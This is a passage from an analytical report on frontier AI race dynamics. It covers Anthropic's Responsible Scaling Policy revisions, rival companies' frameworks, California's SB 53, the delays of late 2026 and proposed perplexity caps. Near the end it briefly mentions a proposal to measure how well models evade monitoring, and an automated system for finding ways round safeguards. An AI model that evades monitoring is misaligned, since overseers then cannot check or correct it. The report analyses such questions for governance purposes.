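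Another version of the experiment could test a conditional commitment. The leader would visibly bind itself to match the follower's reported speed, with reports that are wrong 20 percent of the time. The follower would then average 4.2 from Safe and 2.4 from Fast, so it should play Safe. In theory, Safe is the follower's better choice whenever the report is right more than half the time, so this commitment tolerates more error than an unconditional promise does. But the leader would play Fast against a safe follower after every false report. With 20 percent error, that would cause a disaster in one race in ten.

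In some sessions, a computer should pick the leader's speed. If followers react more strongly when the leader chose Safe than when the computer assigned it, they are responding partly to what they infer about the leader from that choice. In other sessions, each player should run only one race, since AI developers may not get to practise.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in Safe play among followers from 50 to 65 percent, the experiment would need about 170 followers in each condition, each making a single decision. Fernández Domingos and Han had between 97 and 136 players at each level of risk, counting both sides of every pair.

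## The record of company safety policies, 2023 to 2026

No one has yet tested binding promises in an experimental AI race, so the closest evidence is what AI companies have publicly promised since 2023. Anthropic was the first to adopt a safety policy, which it hoped rivals would copy. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, but Anthropic withdrew its central promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing while rivals continued could make the world less safe.

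### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. A later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

The policy set if-then rules for Anthropic's own models. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to pause unless it had a matching set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels. It described Levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined, because it didn't yet know what much stronger models would require.

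The promise applied almost regardless of what rivals did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to one exception, an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had hoped its example would encourage other companies to write similar policies, which might become industry standards or laws. It calls this effect a race to the top. It had also hoped that when its models crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade companies and governments to act.

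In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks the effect is strongest when Anthropic is the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

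In most models of AI races, a developer gains from caution only if its rivals become more cautious in response. In Amodei's account, caution also helps a developer by attracting good researchers, even if no rival reacts. But recruits can respond only to practices they can see, and a practice that helps with hiring may be a much smaller sacrifice than months of lost progress. Amodei also has an interest in this account being believed, and he gives no figures to support it.

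### The companies that followed

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI announces a team to prepare for catastrophic risks and write a policy on them |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
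| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| February 2025 | Deadline for the Seoul signatories to publish their own frameworks |

Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight.

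The order of events fits Anthropic's account, but it also fits other explanations. All three companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The research organisation now called METR, which had helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, was urging every developer to adopt one. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, so the summit may explain the timing better than Anthropic's example does.

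There is no comparison group, such as a similar industry that faced the same governments but where no company went first. Only three companies are in the early part of the sequence, and they hire from the same pool of researchers. OpenAI might have written its framework in the same month even if Anthropic had published nothing.

There is better evidence that Anthropic influenced what the frameworks contain. Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's policy, and that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This would count as success for a developer that wanted a common standard. It is much weaker evidence of an effect on the race itself, since nothing in this sequence of events indicates that a competitor delayed training or releasing a model because of Anthropic's promises.

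The Seoul commitments were strongly worded but carried no penalty for breaking them. Signatories agreed to define the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft framework by the February 2025 deadline. It said a revised version would follow within three months but, although the delay was public, did not publish the finished framework until August.

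### How the promise changed

Anthropic had revised its policy several times before its 2026 rewrite. In October 2024 it changed the interval for testing its models from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the Level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access and skill. It first applied Level 3 to a model later that month.

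Anthropic recorded each change publicly and gave reasons, some of them good. For instance, the insider threat matters less if the main worry is that thousands of users will get round a model's safeguards. But the policy had reached its ninth version by July 2026, and Anthropic's board can approve another after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the board. Anthropic can wait to publish a new version until the day it takes effect. Rivals can see a detailed promise, but it binds Anthropic weakly at best because the company can rewrite it without notice.

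Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 24 February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause alone. In the introduction, Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

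Whether one lab's pause reduces risk depends on which labs continue. In Gan's main scenario, one lab that almost stopped research lowered the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent, even though its rivals continued. But Gan assumes the labs start out alike. A pause could instead do harm if the lab would otherwise have published research that made its rivals safer, or won the race with a safer system. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in believing that it is such a lab, but the belief could still be true.

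Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took longer and gave ambiguous results, and stronger models existed by the time they ended. The higher safety levels might also require security that no company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

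Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could force it to pause or buy very expensive safeguards. A firm promise can therefore make a company less candid about evidence that would oblige it to act. Version 3.0 instead calls for Anthropic to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, including on some models it uses only internally, and to say whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

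Their initial reaction to the change was negative, and they still list several objections:

- A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A report that admits to high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect.
- Anthropic let people believe that the old promise was firmer than it was, so they may trust its new promises less.
- Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return.
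- Anthropic could have promised more that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

On balance, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. If rivals thought so too, the old promise gave them little reason to be careful, so withdrawing it made little difference.

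Their most important observation for the problem of hidden practices concerns the starting point. Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors lacked similar ones, under an emergency exception widened in October 2024 to cover this case. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic knows nothing about its rivals, the new policy therefore leaves it with the weaker safeguards, whereas the old one kept the stronger safeguards in place.

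### What Anthropic must know about its rivals

Anthropic lists the commitments that depend on its competitors in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026). Two of them concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research.

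| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying as needed |
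| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own, and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic can't know that it is in the lead without knowing how strong its competitors' unreleased models are and how fast they are improving, and companies guard this information closely. Even if every company were completely open, rivals may be only a few months behind, in which case Anthropic would have no clear lead. That problem is more likely than a competitor staying vague about its progress to keep Anthropic racing, which would work, but it is hard to see why a competitor would want it.

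Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors requires evidence about all of them. Suppose there are four, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of providing strong evidence of its safety. The chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. A single secretive company releases Anthropic from the obligation to delay, even if that company is careful.

Anthropic can more easily learn about a single better safeguard, because a competitor may publish it. The commitment concerning such a safeguard is therefore the most likely to apply in practice, but it is also the mildest.

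None of the three requires Anthropic to delay when a close competitor is careless, or when Anthropic can't tell whether the competitor is careless. A race is most dangerous in that case, which is also the one Anthropic's collective-action argument describes. If all companies waited for strong evidence about one another, they would also face the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

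Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. Good evidence about rivals could oblige it to slow down, so it has some incentive not to look very hard for it. The policy partly guards against this. If Anthropic justifies going ahead despite high industry-wide risk by pointing to the risks that other developers already pose, it must report what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards. If this reasoning plays a major role, both its board and the Trust must approve. Since version 3.1, the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in circumstances that Appendix A doesn't cover.

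### Permission to match a careless rival

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

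A release is easier to observe than the facts Anthropic's delay commitments depend on. Outsiders can test whether a released model helps with dangerous requests, but they can't see how well its developer protects the weights. OpenAI also keeps its stronger safeguards until it has evidence against a rival, as Anthropic did under its old policy.

If only two companies existed and both followed OpenAI's rule faithfully, the rule couldn't lead them to undercut each other's safeguards, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But if a third company had no such rule, both could lower their safeguards to just above that company's level, provided each judged that the overall risk wouldn't rise much.

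Google DeepMind had already added a broader caveat, writing that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Allowances for careless rivals appeared at Anthropic in October 2024, at Google DeepMind in February 2025 and at OpenAI in April 2025. This sequence supports the claim that companies copy escape clauses about as well as the spread of safety frameworks supports the claim that they copy good examples.

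### Whether companies kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures about their conduct, using a detailed guide based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

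A zero in this study means that a company disclosed nothing that earned credit. The company might have poor security, or it might have good security and say nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. A rival reading the scores couldn't tell which either, so the study measures the visibility of compliance better than compliance itself.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 written safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Few companies set numerical limits on acceptable risk or stated what capabilities would make them pause development. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. The gap between 35 and 52 percent is evidence against a strong race to the top, because these practices were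 public and competitors had not copied them.

The two sets of scores aren't comparable, and a company could do well on one and badly on the other. A vague policy is easy to keep and gives auditors less to find fault with than one that promises a great deal. This may be one reason so many policies are vague.

The companies know most about their own practice. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses on its version-history page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one set of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. These admissions make the review more believable, but outsiders can't tell what the review missed.

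Anthropic also grades itself on its newer Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not treat as firm commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards and compared it with outside participants in its bug bounties, who earn rewards for finding weaknesses. Unlike most promises in this field, the goal had both a date and a measurable standard, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result itself.

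Outside checks are expanding. Version 3.4 provides for a third party to review about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its models are safe. It also requires outside review of a Risk Report if the Trust requests it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. In November 2026 METR published findings based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rivals could hardly have learned this from a policy document. But Anthropic invited METR, and other developers are not required to invite outside reviewers.

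### What California law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

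The law therefore makes part of a voluntary promise legally binding. A company may not secretly break its published framework, though it can still weaken the framework openly. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance.

Some information goes only to the state. Developers must regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Competitors don't see most of this information, but they may behave differently if they believe someone is checking.

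Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's main duties. If a developer could gain tens of millions by skipping a safeguard, the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. Bad publicity and the risk of stricter laws are probably stronger deterrents.

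The first public dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could make its case only because OpenAI had published its framework and its assessment of the model, so a developer that discloses more can face more accusations than one that keeps its practices secret.

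Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. The commitments in Appendix A are in a different document, so the duty to comply with a published framework probably doesn't cover them. Anthropic might still break the law if it knowingly made a false statement about how it had applied them.

### From Davos to the delays of November 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and that a somewhat slower pace would give society more time to adapt. Amodei agreed that more time would be better but saw China as the obstacle, because an agreement to slow down would be hard to enforce there. He argued that if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, the race would be mainly between him and Hassabis, and he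 was confident that they could work it out.

The two leaders were stating a preference, and their remarks bound neither company. But the remarks suggest that both saw a coordination problem, in which each would accept restraint if the others did. Five weeks later, Anthropic wrote the same condition into version 3.0.

By 30 November Amodei was calling a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he argued for a slower pace. He announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release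 of new advanced models.

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may give up less than this suggests, since researchers can keep improving existing models while they wait. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on stronger ones. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, so it had not yet added this trial to the policy.

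Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced a pause in the release of its next AI model, less than two weeks after it went public. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company had been facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates. One day's rise can have many causes, but if investors reward a delay, it is a poor costly signal, because a less careful company would also want to announce one. Such a reward might also mean that caution costs developers less money than they fear, which could make rivals more likely to follow.

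### A common limit on capability

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, so neither company could have been responding to the other's announcement. The essay, by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

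Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that their essay names no outside body to verify compliance with the limits.

They suggest perplexity as the measure, as OpenAI's chief scientist had eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

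Small changes in this number can therefore accompany very large changes in ability, but the relationship is loose. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's index of overall capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

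A rule against training any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The extra capability came from reinforcement learning, which produces gains that loss does not measure.

Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. He adds that if only loss is limited, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can tell which of two companies is improving faster but not which is ahead. This is a serious weakness for a rival trying to verify a promise.

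In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap might still slow progress. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown one could expect, and doubts whether the estimate applies to the leading companies, which would have much more reason to improve the later stages of training once a cap was in place.

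Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research, and would place outside evaluators inside the companies. A combination of measures would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to agree on, because someone would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

The exchange did produce one clear case of a company matching another. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but said that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Kaplan released Anthropic's own curve and wrote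 that he was responding in kind. The cause is therefore on record, which was never true of the frameworks of 2023 and 2024. But Kaplan was matching a disclosure, which a company can do in days and without delaying any models.
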